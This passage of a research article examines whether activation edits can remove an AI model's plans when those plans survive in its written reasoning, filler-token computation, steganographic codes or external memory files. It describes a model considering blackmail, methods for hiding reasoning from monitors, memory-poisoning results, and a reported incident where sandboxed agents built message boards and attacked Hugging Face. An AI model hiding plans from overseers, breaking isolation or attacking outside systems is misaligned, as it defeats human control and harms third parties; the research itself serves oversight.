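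The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that the text grows at most polynomially with the input, and that the number of bits per stored value grows only logarithmically. It also requires that producing the replacement doesn't take a long calculation and that the answer is only a few tokens long. The old cache must be discarded too, because it contains results computed from the original chain. If the model can start reasoning again, the limit no longer applies, because each new token adds another forward pass. The recoveries that von Recum and colleagues observed are therefore consistent with the theorem.

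The limit only matters for some tasks. Adding up a list of minutes on a 60-minute dial has a ceiling of 100%, because the order doesn't matter and a shallow circuit can count. A model could in principle recompute the total from the question without its chain of thought.

Another task uses five cups and a long list of rearrangements, each equivalent to an even number of swaps. There are 60 such rearrangements, and the task is to find the one that has the same effect as the whole list. Here the order matters. If shallow circuits can't do everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can, which is a standard but unproved conjecture, then no shallow circuit does better on long random lists than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60. A model that solves such lists reliably then has to pass the current arrangement, in some form, through the text. The difficulty depends on the lists as well as the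 rule, since a shallow circuit could solve the task if almost every list contained at most three rearrangements that move any cups.

He and colleagues trained small transformers to write the running result after each rearrangement. These models solved lists of up to 128 items perfectly. When the researchers erased this chain of results, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Models trained to answer without a chain could track about 8 items with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow, so a model with dozens of layers may still manage a short sequence of dependent steps in a single pass.

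Larger models relied on their text even where the theorem allows them to do without it. On lists of four rearrangements, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time with its chain and 1% of the time when filler replaced it. On a task mathematically equivalent to the dial, where He and colleagues had expected almost no loss, its accuracy fell from 60% to 1%. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that a particular model depended on its chain, but not that every model must.

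Nobody knows the limit of what models can do on ordinary maths problems without written reasoning. Erasing the chain of reasoning lowered four models' accuracy on a standard set of competition problems by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On a harder set, Qwen3-32B was forced to answer after seeing only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its chain, and was right 13%, 33% and 60% of the time. Those partial chains already contained the right answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases, so the model could rarely finish the work by itself. Shuffling the sentences of the full chain made almost no difference, presumably because the model only had to find the sentence with the answer.

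### Consequences for activation edits

An activation edit that starts partway through a chain of thought leaves the earlier sentences in place. Every later token can attend to them, and their cached keys and values were computed before the edit. Suppose a researcher sees that a model has described Kyle's affair as leverage and starts steering it away from blackmail at the next sentence. The steering then has to counteract that sentence and the emails about the affair for as long as the model writes. Deleting the sentence as well would help, but the model could use the emails to write it again.

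If steering weakens a plan without removing it, the sentences written during the edit reflect both the steering and the plan, and all of them become input for later tokens. The hint experiment suggests that even a slight bias can build up this way and remain after its source is gone. An edit can therefore keep affecting the output after the researcher switches it off. A weakened plan can also influence later text through sentences that don't mention it, and someone searching the text for the plan would miss them.

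The method that Macar and colleagues used for hints could measure this. A researcher would take text written under steering, switch the steering off, rerun prefill, and sample many continuations from several points in the text. If blackmail stayed rarer than after unsteered text of the same length, the edit's effect would be persisting through the text. If blackmail returned to its usual rate, the effect must have depended on the steering itself or on the edited cache. Continuing from the old cache with the steering off would show which.

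The theorem also helps predict where an edit is likely to work. A plan that follows from the prompt in a few steps, like the threat to Kyle, is hard to remove by editing the text because the model can derive it again at any point. If a plan depends on a long calculation, the intermediate results in the text are a better target. Changing the recorded position of the cups after fifty moves should change the final answer, unless the model repeats the calculation, as the model in Li's experiment went back to a changed field. The researcher also has to know which words record the position, which is harder when the text isn't readable.

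## Filler tokens and encoded text

To change the recorded position of the cups, a researcher has to find the words that record it, and sometimes there are none. A model can process a row of dots, called filler tokens, before it answers and use their positions to compute things that never appear in the text. The dots have no relevant content, so the results exist only in the model's activations and key-value cache. In other cases the words do record the position, but in a code that a reader doesn't recognise. This encoded text keeps the information in the tokens themselves, which an activation edit doesn't change.

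### What extra positions add

Suppose 100 dots come between a question and its answer. A dot has the same embedding in every text, so its embedding contains no information about the question. But attention can bring information from the question to each dot's position, where later layers can process it. The dots therefore give every layer 100 more positions to compute on in parallel.

As with any longer text, the extra positions from filler tokens don't let the model carry out more steps in succession. The model can pass a result back to layer 1 at the next position by writing it as a word, but not by writing a dot, because the dot is the same whatever the model has computed.

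Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) accept this limit in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* but argue that dots can still help with problems that involve many independent comparisons.

Their main example is a list of items made of digits. The model has to say whether the list contains three items whose sum is zero in every digit, ignoring tens:

$$x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv 0 \pmod{10}$$

In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10. A list of 12 items has 220 possible triples, but one attention layer compares only pairs. Each dot can add one pair in one layer, such as 22 and 13, which gives 35. In the next layer, the dot checks whether the list contains the item that completes the sum, here 75. The answer's position then checks whether any dot found a match. For 12 items this takes 66 dots, one for each pair, and the number of layers doesn't grow with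 the list.

### From no benefit to special training

Pfau and colleagues cite 2023 tests by Tamera Lanham and colleagues and by Kshitij Sachan, in which two commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, performed no better with filler tokens than when they answered immediately.

Pfau and colleagues then trained a transformer with 4 layers and 34 million parameters on the digit problem. With 12 items of three digits each, its accuracy was 100% with dots but 66% without them, and 66% is close to guessing. In an easier task, the model had to count pairs that sum to zero, but the information needed to decode the digits came only at the end of the prompt. It scored 93.6% with filler, 78.7% without and 95.1% with a written chain of thought.

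The model needed special training to use the dots. Half of its training examples included the sums of pairs that it would have to compute while processing the dots. A model trained on dots alone did no better than one without dots. Training on reasoning in which each step depended on the one before also failed to transfer to dots in eight of nine runs. Ordinary written reasoning mostly has this serial form, so it was unclear whether training on ordinary text would teach a language model to use filler.

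*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes experiments by Ryan Greenblatt in which recent Gemini and Claude models benefited from filler tokens without being trained to use them. On questions that require chaining three facts, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

### Gains and failures in large models

Two studies from July 2026 measured the effect more widely. Brauer and colleagues used four tasks. Two are additions: a known fact plus a given number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and the atomic numbers of two elements. The third asks for a letter in the name of a city or element that the model has to identify first. The last is a system of equations with nonsense names, for example bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, followed by a question such as the value of 2cad − 29 (which is 129). The table gives accuracy without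 filler and with a favourable amount of it:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | not reported | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Letter of an unstated name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | not reported |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally when the task was to add a fact and a number, while accuracy was about ten points lower with scrambled sequences. Filler before the question didn't help, as expected, because dots placed there can't attend to the question. Kimi K2.5, which normally reasons in writing, also benefited from filler it wrote itself. But Qwen 3 480B, a model of similar size, gained only four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

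Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, animal names and random tokens. Their tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating nested arithmetic with five to seven operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. The next table shows the effect of counting from 1 to 100 on the ten models whose replies the researchers could start themselves:

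| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% → 12.6% | 31.5% → 35.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
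| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | 99.3% → 99.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

The other three models could still reason in writing, and the researchers discarded the replies in which they did. Claude Opus 4.6's score on nested arithmetic rose from 61.7% to 91.7%, but about 90% of its replies contained written reasoning and were discarded, and the few that remained may have been to easier problems.

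None of the open-weight models clearly gained on nested arithmetic. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model needs some ability at a task before filler can help, but DeepSeek V3.2 started out more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still gained nothing. The number of dependent steps may not explain the result either, since DeepSeek V3 gained most on the system of equations, which also requires several steps in a row.

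### Filler that changes the model's mode

Filler can also affect accuracy without giving the model useful room to compute. Qwen3.5-397B, run on the researchers' own servers with ten worked examples, solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler. Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, while names of animals or fruits lowered it to zero. These names caused the model to abandon the short answer format and write very long outputs.

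Some of the gains may have a similar cause. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without worked examples, and adding counting as filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. Those positions had no access to the numbers, so they can't have helped multiply them. The researchers suggest that the filler may change how the model distributes attention or shift the position of the answer.

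A test with a hidden instruction has the same ambiguity. The system prompt told the model to reply "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. Counting raised Claude Opus 4.5's compliance from 33.5% to 44.5% without making its other answers less accurate. Qwen3-235B's compliance rose from 0% to 98.8%, but its accuracy on the remaining problems fell from 69.4% to 52.1%. It is easy to check whether a product is odd, since both numbers must be odd, so Qwen seems more likely to have started following the instruction than to have gained the capacity to compute. With a harder condition involving division by seven, filler gave neither model a significant gain.

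Training didn't reliably add the ability to benefit from filler tokens. Reinforcement learning shifted Qwen3-235B toward certain kinds of filler and improved its multiplication, but afterwards it did about as well without filler. Training it to imitate Claude's filler sequences also failed, presumably because the text contains none of the computation that made the filler useful to Claude.

### What researchers found at the dots

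Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and found that the filler positions did contain information about the question. On average, when the models answered correctly, the first number appeared at the first few dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. If the question asked for the atomic number of tungsten (74) plus that of carbon (6), for instance, one would expect 74, then 6, then 80. When the models were wrong, both atomic numbers were usually present but the sum was not, so the models had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

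For the system of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but they were spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This supports the view that dots give the model more room to compute within a single pass rather than a longer sequence of steps, although the comparison is only visual and covers one task.

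Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing what to look for. They collected the tokens that the logit lens produced at all filler positions, subtracted what was common to all examples, and gave the 50 strongest tokens to another language model. Its first two guesses contained the right values in 82% to 94% of correctly answered examples, depending on the task and model. When it received tokens from a different example, the rate fell to about 1%.

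The second model relied partly on context, apparently using element names to choose among the numbers in the list. For two atomic numbers in DeepSeek V3, its success fell from 82% to 36% when everything except numbers was removed from the list. That is about how often both numbers were already at the top of the list. The method also suits facts and sums because each has its own token. A plan to mislead someone might leave related words in the activations, but it has no single token to look for.

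To find out whether the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues copied the cached keys and values for the dots, at every layer, from a source problem into another problem. With 100 dots and one fact to recall, the answer to the source problem rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In the two-fact task, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying all 53, and copying the other 41 had little effect.

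In the system of equations, the copied entries changed the answer in 35% of cases, mostly to one that was wrong for both problems. The answer stayed the same in the other 65%, even though every entry for the dots came from a different problem. The model could have worked out the answer again from the question, whose entries were intact. It might also have used entries after the dots, such as those for "Answer:", which probably still reflected the original dots because the researchers ran prefill on both problems before copying. Recomputing these later entries after the copy would distinguish the two explanations.

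The copied entries contain a competing value, so none of these edits only removes the computation. Pfau and colleagues came closer to doing that with their small model. They froze everything except the final attention layer, retrained that layer with access to fewer dots, and found that accuracy fell as they removed dots. An equivalent test in the large models would replace the filler entries with ones computed without access to the question and check whether accuracy falls to the level without filler. Baherwani and colleagues did block that access, but in a case where the gain didn't depend on it.

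They also patched all filler positions, one layer at a time, in Qwen3-235B on the variable-counting task. Using animal names as filler helps a lot on this task, while Fibonacci numbers help only a little. Inserting activations from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers closed over 90% of the gap at the tested layers up to layer 30, but none of it from layer 70 onward. Patching every filler position in an early layer is almost the same as changing the filler words, so the early-layer results don't show where the useful computation happens.

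### A code with one bit per sentence

A simple code shows how different the second case is. Suppose a model is writing travel advice and has settled on one of four cities to recommend at the end. In each sentence, it uses "big" to stand for 0 and "large" to stand for 1. Two sentences are enough to record the choice:

| Bits | City |
|---|---|
| 00 | Rome |
| 01 | Lima |
| 10 | Oslo |
| 11 | Cairo |

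The model writes, "Look for a hotel near a large park. A big breakfast will save you time." The bits are 1 and 0, so the city is Oslo, although the text doesn't mention it.

If the provider clears the cache and runs prefill again, the embeddings of "large" and "big" enter layer 1 as before. A model that can apply the code can still recover the city, Oslo. Overwriting the cached entries for both sentences would hide the bits only until the next prefill.

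A paraphrase removes them. Suppose another model rewrites the sentences with the same meaning but picks "big" or "large" at random. Each bit is then right half the time, and both are right a quarter of the time, which is no better than guessing among four cities. The rewriting does have to be thorough. If it keeps the original word with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks at random, each bit is right with probability $0.9 + 0.1/2 = 0.95$ and still carries

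$$1 - H(0.05) \approx 0.71 \text{ bits}$$

where $H(0.05)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, that a 5% chance of error leaves.

Replacing tokens affects filler differently from encoded text. Replacing filler dots with the numbers from 1 to 100 changes every filler token, but the model can still compute the same hidden values at the new positions.

This suggests testing for a code by paraphrasing the reasoning, letting the model continue, and checking whether it still gets the right answer. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) credits earlier work with proposing paraphrase as a defence against encoded reasoning. A drop in accuracy does not prove there was a code, because von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing ordinary, readable reasoning also makes models less accurate. Unchanged accuracy does not rule out a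 code either, since *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) shows that a code carried by the choice of ideas survives paraphrase better than one carried by keywords.

### Can models write and use such codes?

A model that records Oslo in two words only has to hide information it already has. Hiding a calculation is harder, because the model has to work out each step, encode it in suitable text, and use the encoded result in the next step. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compares three abilities. In steganographic messaging, the model hides given information in innocent-looking text. In encoded reasoning, it reasons in a form that is visibly strange. Steganographic reasoning combines the two, and the model calculates inside text that seems to be about something else.

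Schulz and colleagues asked models to answer an ordinary question while keeping track of a changing value, such as the position of a ball under one of five cups. The models had to record the value at each step using a given code. A separate model rated how suspicious the text looked. The researchers tried reinforcement learning, prompting with examples, and training on finished examples.

With prompting, several models could hide values they were given accurately and without raising suspicion. Essentially none could do this for values they had to calculate. They usually got the first few right and then guessed. Schulz and colleagues think that the models computed those first values internally and wrote them down, but didn't use the written values in later steps. On the cup task, no model was more accurate with steganographic reasoning than when it answered immediately. GPT-5.5 did improve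 when it could use encoded reasoning that was visibly strange.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and learned to hide messages within about 100 training steps. But after 760 steps of training in steganographic reasoning, it encoded only 69% of values correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Training on finished examples taught steganographic reasoning to some models on some tasks, but took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as teaching them to hide messages.

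The exception was a cover task whose answer involves many arbitrary choices. On that task, GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models that could track a two-valued state over 24 steps. It gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered immediately. With reinforcement learning, the Qwen model reached 100% encoding accuracy within about 20 steps. A larger Qwen model learned to use the code even when the researchers rewarded only its final answer. So the difficulty of encoding depends strongly on how much freedom the visible text leaves.

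In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) prompted 34 models to reason inside innocuous text and found that current frontier models could not sustain this. They did worse this way than with filler tokens such as dots in every combination of model and task family, possibly because a model using filler doesn't have to produce convincing text at the same time.

Some training does produce codes that a model uses. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* describes a model that learned to encode parts of its reasoning to avoid a penalty and still relied on the encoded text for its task. Schulz and colleagues point out that this reasoning avoided the penalised words but stayed legible. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for solving a second problem while a monitor penalised any sign of that problem in the reasoning about the first. The model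 wrote empty reasoning instead of learning a code, and replacing that reasoning with a single random token didn't reduce its accuracy.

### Editing filler and editing code

An activation edit can reach all of a plan that exists only at filler positions, but it has to cover the positions and layers that hold the plan. In one of the tasks, changing 12 of 53 positions had nearly the full effect. Rerunning prefill without the edit restores the plan, as with other plans stored in the cache, but an edit active during prefill changes the plan as the model forms it.

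The model may still derive the same plan from the question without using the filler dots. Its accuracy without filler gives a rough idea of how often it could. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of the equation problems without filler and 61% with it, so it seems to need the extra positions for many of them. A plan that depends on those positions should be easier to remove than one the model can derive in a single step.

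Encoded text is harder to deal with because the edit doesn't change words that are already there:

| Action | Plan held at filler positions | Plan encoded in words |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the cache entries at those positions | removed there | hidden until the next prefill |
| Rerun prefill with no edit | comes back | still in the text |
| Rerun prefill with the edit active | changed, if the edit covers it | still in the text, though the model may not decode it |
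| Replace the tokens with equivalent ones | computed again | removed, if the code depends on wording |

Steering that starts before the model writes the coded words "large" and "big" can change which words it picks, so the text would record a different city or none. Steering that starts afterwards has to stop the model from decoding those words for as long as they remain in the context.

A model has to translate a code back into something it can use, so the decoded content might be found in its activations. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a model to reason in a cipher, and Baherwani and colleagues report that the logit lens could reconstruct the hidden reasoning from that model's activations. An edit could target this decoded content, but the next unedited pass over the same text would decode it again.

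A hidden code is probably not the first explanation to consider when a plan survives an edit in a current model. Models have trouble calculating in a hidden code without training or an unusually convenient cover task. But they can hide a finished decision much more easily, and a plan such as "recommend Oslo" needs only two bits.

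## Agents that keep notes outside the model

A model that can write files can save a plan in plain words, such as "recommend Oslo", and read it a week later, when the conversation and its key-value cache no longer exist. An activation edit doesn't change the file, so the plan can return whenever the model rereads it without the edit.

### How a note leaves the model and comes back

Anthropic's developer page *Memory tool* describes a memory feature that Anthropic introduced for its Claude models in September 2025. The model can't open files itself. To save a note, it writes a command containing the file's name and text, and the developer's application carries out the command on its own storage. To read the note later, the model writes a command to view the file. The application adds the file's text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which computes keys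 and values for the new tokens as it does for any other text.

The application controls what the model gets back when it reads a file it saved earlier. If someone has changed the file since, the model gets the changed version and has no other copy to compare it with.

When a developer switches on the memory tool, Anthropic's software adds an instruction to the prompt to view the memory directory first and record progress. The instruction includes the warning "Your context window might be reset at any moment". For long programming projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session write a progress log and a checklist of features, and that each later session start by reading them. These notes work as a stored plan, so a new session can continue without exploring the code again or retracing earlier decisions.

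Developers also have ways to shorten a conversation that is still running. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes one in which Claude writes a summary that replaces the older part of the conversation. The developer can keep the most recent turns word for word and can supply different instructions for the summary. If the summary mentions the plan, the plan stays in the context in new words. (A plan encoded in the choice of words would probably be lost, as in any paraphrase.)

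OpenAI offers a similar feature that returns an encrypted item instead of readable text. According to its documentation, the item carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next run and is not meant for people to interpret. An outside researcher therefore can't check it for a plan.

A third method deletes text without summarising it. Once a conversation passes a set length, Anthropic's context editing replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text, but by default it keeps the tool calls. A plan that an agent saves therefore stays in the context, because the agent writes the plan's text inside the call. If the agent reads a plan from a file, the text is a tool result, which the software may later remove, but the agent can then open the file again.

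All three methods change the text itself, whereas evicting cache entries does not. To get exact results, the provider has to recompute the cache entries for everything after the changed text, which erases any edits made to those entries.

An agent can also store several copies of a plan. Anthropic says that Claude Code, its programming agent, combines compaction with two separate memory systems. Correcting a note in one memory system wouldn't change a compaction summary or another note that contained the same plan.

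### One plan over two sessions

In another version of the holiday-planning example, the assistant saves the line "Book the train before the hotel" because it has found that the train is nearly full. The first session then ends.

In the second session, the user asks the assistant to make the bookings. The assistant opens the file, and the line enters its context. A researcher has a steering vector that favours booking the hotel first, adds it in the middle layers while the model processes the line and the next few tokens, and then switches it off. The assistant looks at some hotels, then opens the file again to check what to do next.

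| Moment | File | Context | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of session one | original line | discarded | discarded |
| First reading, with steering | original line | original line | lower layers unchanged, upper layers edited |
| After the steering stops | original line | original line | same as before, with the edited entries still there |
| Second reading | original line | original line, twice | edited entries for the first copy, new entries for the second |

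Between the two readings, the edit can keep affecting the assistant through the cached entries, which may be why it looks at hotels. The second reading adds the same words at new positions, and the model computes their keys and values with the steering off. The new copy may still pick up some of the edit's effect by attending to the edited entries and to the text about hotels. But its wording is intact and it is the most recent statement of the plan. In Li's experiments, a restatement near the end of the prompt usually outweighed a conclusion the model had stored earlier, so the assistant has a good chance of returning to the plan.

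If the researcher steers every token, the edit also applies when the assistant reads the line a second time. The context still contains two copies of the line, and the steering has to outweigh both until the session ends. In a third session without steering, the assistant would open the file and find the original plan.

Correcting the file has different limits. The memory tool has a command for replacing text, so a person or the assistant itself could change the line to "Book the hotel before the train". Every later session would then get the new line without steering. In the current session, however, the old line is still in the context, along with anything the model has already concluded from it. The correction also doesn't change the reason for the plan, which is that the train is nearly full. An assistant that checks the timetable could again decide to book the train first.

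| Change made in session two | Rest of session two | Session three, without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Steer during the first reading only | the plan can return at the second reading | the plan returns from the file |
| Steer every token | depends on the strength of the steering | the plan returns from the file |
| Correct the file | the old line is still in the context | the plan returns only if the model derives it again or finds another copy |
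| Correct the file and restart the session | the plan returns only if the model derives it again or finds another copy | same |

An edit's effects can outlast the session if the agent takes notes while the edit is active. Suppose the steered assistant updates its file to say that the hotel comes first. In the next session, the assistant reads this line and follows the changed plan, even though no edit is active. If it has already booked the hotel, that booking also remains after the edit is removed. To find out how long an edit's effects last, researchers should therefore compare the files and bookings before and after the edit.

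The table assumes that each session computes the file's keys and values afresh instead of reusing stored ones.

### Planted rules and later decisions

The best evidence on how notes affect later sessions comes from security research. Researchers plant an unauthorised rule in material that an agent processes, remove the material, and check whether the agent follows the rule in a new session. The rule reaches the new session through the agent's notes, as the agent's own plan would.

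*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one example, a rule requires the agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The later task is a request for an ordinary summary that mentions neither the rule nor the company.

Agents that had saved a rule from an outside source, such as a document, followed it in 59% to 76% of later tasks, depending on the system and model. When the saved rule came from the earlier task's instructions, they followed it in 75% to 90% of later tasks. In about 56% of later sessions with rules from outside sources, the agent made the planted choice, completed the task and showed no unusual behaviour. A person who checked only whether the work was complete and orderly would have missed these cases.

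These rates are high partly because they include only cases in which the agent had saved the whole rule. The first task also explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and the researchers prompted it once more if it hadn't saved the rule. Wang and colleagues warn that the new session could contain other material from the first session, so the main experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory. They scored only the planted decision, not the steps leading up to it, so their results are relevant only to the forward condition for planning.

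A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating memory. Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, processed a web page and then started a new session with only its memory files. It made the planted choice in 42.5% of sessions after a page with a planted text, compared with 2.5% after a page with a harmless image. This comparison includes agents that never saved the rule from the text; 60% saved it. In six sessions, the agent made the planted choice even though the researchers' check found no saved rule. The check may have missed a partial note, or the influence may have come from somewhere else.

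Wang and colleagues also varied how many unrelated sessions came between the planted rule and the test. Among agents that had saved the rule at the start, the share that followed it fell from 70% with no session in between to 60% with four for GPT-5, and from 62.5% to 50% for Gemini. The number of agents that still had the rule in memory also fell, presumably because some had rewritten or deleted it while updating their notes. In a few cases, an agent didn't follow the rule with no session in between but did after four.

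Whether an agent saves misleading content can make a large difference to its later behaviour. *OpenClaw*-style agents can run tasks in the background, and *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) tests whether misleading content picked up during these tasks affects a fresh session. The paper varied the prompt that led the agent to save its notes. Across four versions of the prompt, the average rate at which the content shaped the agent's later behaviour rose from 17.8% to 75.6%. These figures are for agents without web search, which would have let them check some of the content.

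### A note has no effect until the agent reads it

In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a programming agent was connected to a memory store containing four notes relevant to its task. Its instructions encouraged it to use the notes, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. When the software put an index of the notes into the context, agents began to look up the full notes, in one run within seconds. The study had only 12 graded runs, and other agents may consult their notes more readily. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a saved plan is active just because the file exists.

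Anthropic notes that the memory tool's view command shortens files longer than 16,000 characters, so a plan near the end of a long file may reach the model only if the agent requests that part.

An agent can also inherit text without choosing to read it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents told to maximise a fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models kept to this goal under pressure, but they often drifted from it when continuing from the history of a weaker agent that had drifted. The goal was still part of the task, so having the right goal in the context isn't always enough to outweigh a long record of pursuing another one. This effect could help someone trying to correct a plan, but correcting one line of a file may do little if the context still contains a long history of following the old plan.

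### A message board shared by 1,200 agents

Notes can outlast the agent that wrote them and affect other agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tests in which agents had to exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store, and began doing so. Several hundred of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

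The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

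The agents' environments sometimes reset, which returned an agent's own memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. Some agents apparently began to back up their notes there for this reason. The agent that had started the board also passed its findings to a newer agent with the same task and much more time. The newer agent concluded from them that it didn't need to repeat an inspection the first agent had already done. Anthropic's progress logs serve the same purpose, but the developer hadn't sanctioned the notes in this case.

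The board supplied the means for the attack and some of the plans, and messages on it also directed other agents' work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that came from this newer agent, directly or through others. But agents also had their own reasons for joining the attack. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest time, and found that 97 wanted access to, or information about, the system that would score their work. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour.

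The loss of an earlier board is more relevant to re-derivation. OpenAI told METR that it had switched to a fresh copy of the software store on July 6, which erased the messages on that board. By July 8, agents in new tests had set up two more, and the agent that started the main one didn't know about the other. Erasing the text had removed any plans it contained, but agents with the same tools and similar tasks came up with the same way to communicate.

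Training may partly explain why the agents made new boards. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. Such a tendency would be in the weights, which don't change when someone edits activations or deletes a file. So the new boards show that a behaviour can return without a stored plan, but not how much of it the agents worked out from the situation and how much they had learned.

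The incident shows how much text an edit to one agent's activations would leave in place for the others to read, but it wasn't a test of such edits and can't show whether steering an agent would have made it ignore the board. METR worked from messages and transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. It also had no comparison group of similar agents without a board. METR used AI agents for most of the analysis because there was too much text for people to read, and it warns that these agents made mistakes.

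### The missing test

No published study seems to have edited an agent's activations, stopped the edit, and then let the agent reread its unchanged notes. The prediction that the agent will return to its plan is therefore based on how transformers process text, and on separate experiments on steering and on memory.

*TASK Memory* (2026) steers a model while it uses a saved note, with one vector that makes it adopt the note and another that makes it hold back. The method chooses between them for each note and each request, because a note that matters for one request may be irrelevant to the next. A general push to follow the context would make the model follow irrelevant notes too. Using steering to suppress a plan saved in a file would raise the reverse problem, because a general push to ignore notes would also affect the useful ones.

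*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses steering vectors to store skills that an agent has learned from experience, and also tests a version that adds written instructions. A memory stored as a steering vector comes back as an activation edit instead of as tokens, so a person who searched the agent's notes for a plan could miss it.

Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested whether steering vectors could store facts and preferences for two Qwen models. The models used a stored fact cleanly at most 15% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% when the fact was in the context. Jumle argues that a stored vector is a fixed average, while attention to text in the context computes a new result for every question. This suggests a fixed steering vector may also be a poor way to cancel a specific note. It might weaken a general preference for trains, but the model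 could still look up the line in its notes about booking the train first. Jumle tested adding information, though, and removing it may be easier.

A direct test would need a plan that the agent can't work out again from its task. The researcher could decide by a coin toss whether the file says to book the train or the hotel first, and make sure that nothing else favours either. The agent would then carry out the bookings in a new session, with and without the file, and with different edits. Let $p$ be the rate at which it follows the order given by the coin. The share of the file's influence that survives an edit is

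$$S = \frac{p_{\text{edit, file}} - p_{\text{edit, no file}}}{p_{\text{no edit, file}} - p_{\text{no edit, no file}}}$$

The runs without the file are needed because steering alone may change the order of the bookings. In an invented example, an unedited agent follows the coin 90% of the time with the file and 50% without it, a difference of 40 points. If it follows the coin 86% of the time after a temporary edit and a second reading, and still 50% without the file, then $S = 36/40 = 0.9$, so nearly all of the file's influence has survived. If steering every token lowers the rates to 40% with the file and 30% without it, then $S = 10/40 = 0.25$.

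The plan might also return without a second reading of the file, because the effect of a temporary edit wears off with time. To rule this out, some runs should replace the second reading with neutral text of the same length. The researcher would have to make the agent open the file, which *Delivery, Not Storage* shows it may not do by itself, and keep it from rewriting the file during the edit. Repeating the experiment with a plan that does follow from the task, such as booking a nearly full train first, would show how much re-deriving the plan adds to its recovery.

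Much of the software for such a test exists. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains a framework for evaluating agents, and AISI's *Compaction* lists several ways to shorten a conversation during a test. One has a model summarise the history, another removes content such as tool results and reasoning, and a third keeps only a set percentage of the input. A researcher could compare them to find out which keep a plan in the context while the file is closed. The framework also supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's compaction, but outside researchers can't edit the activations of those companies' closed models, so the test would have to use an open model that is good enough at using tools to keep and follow its own notes.
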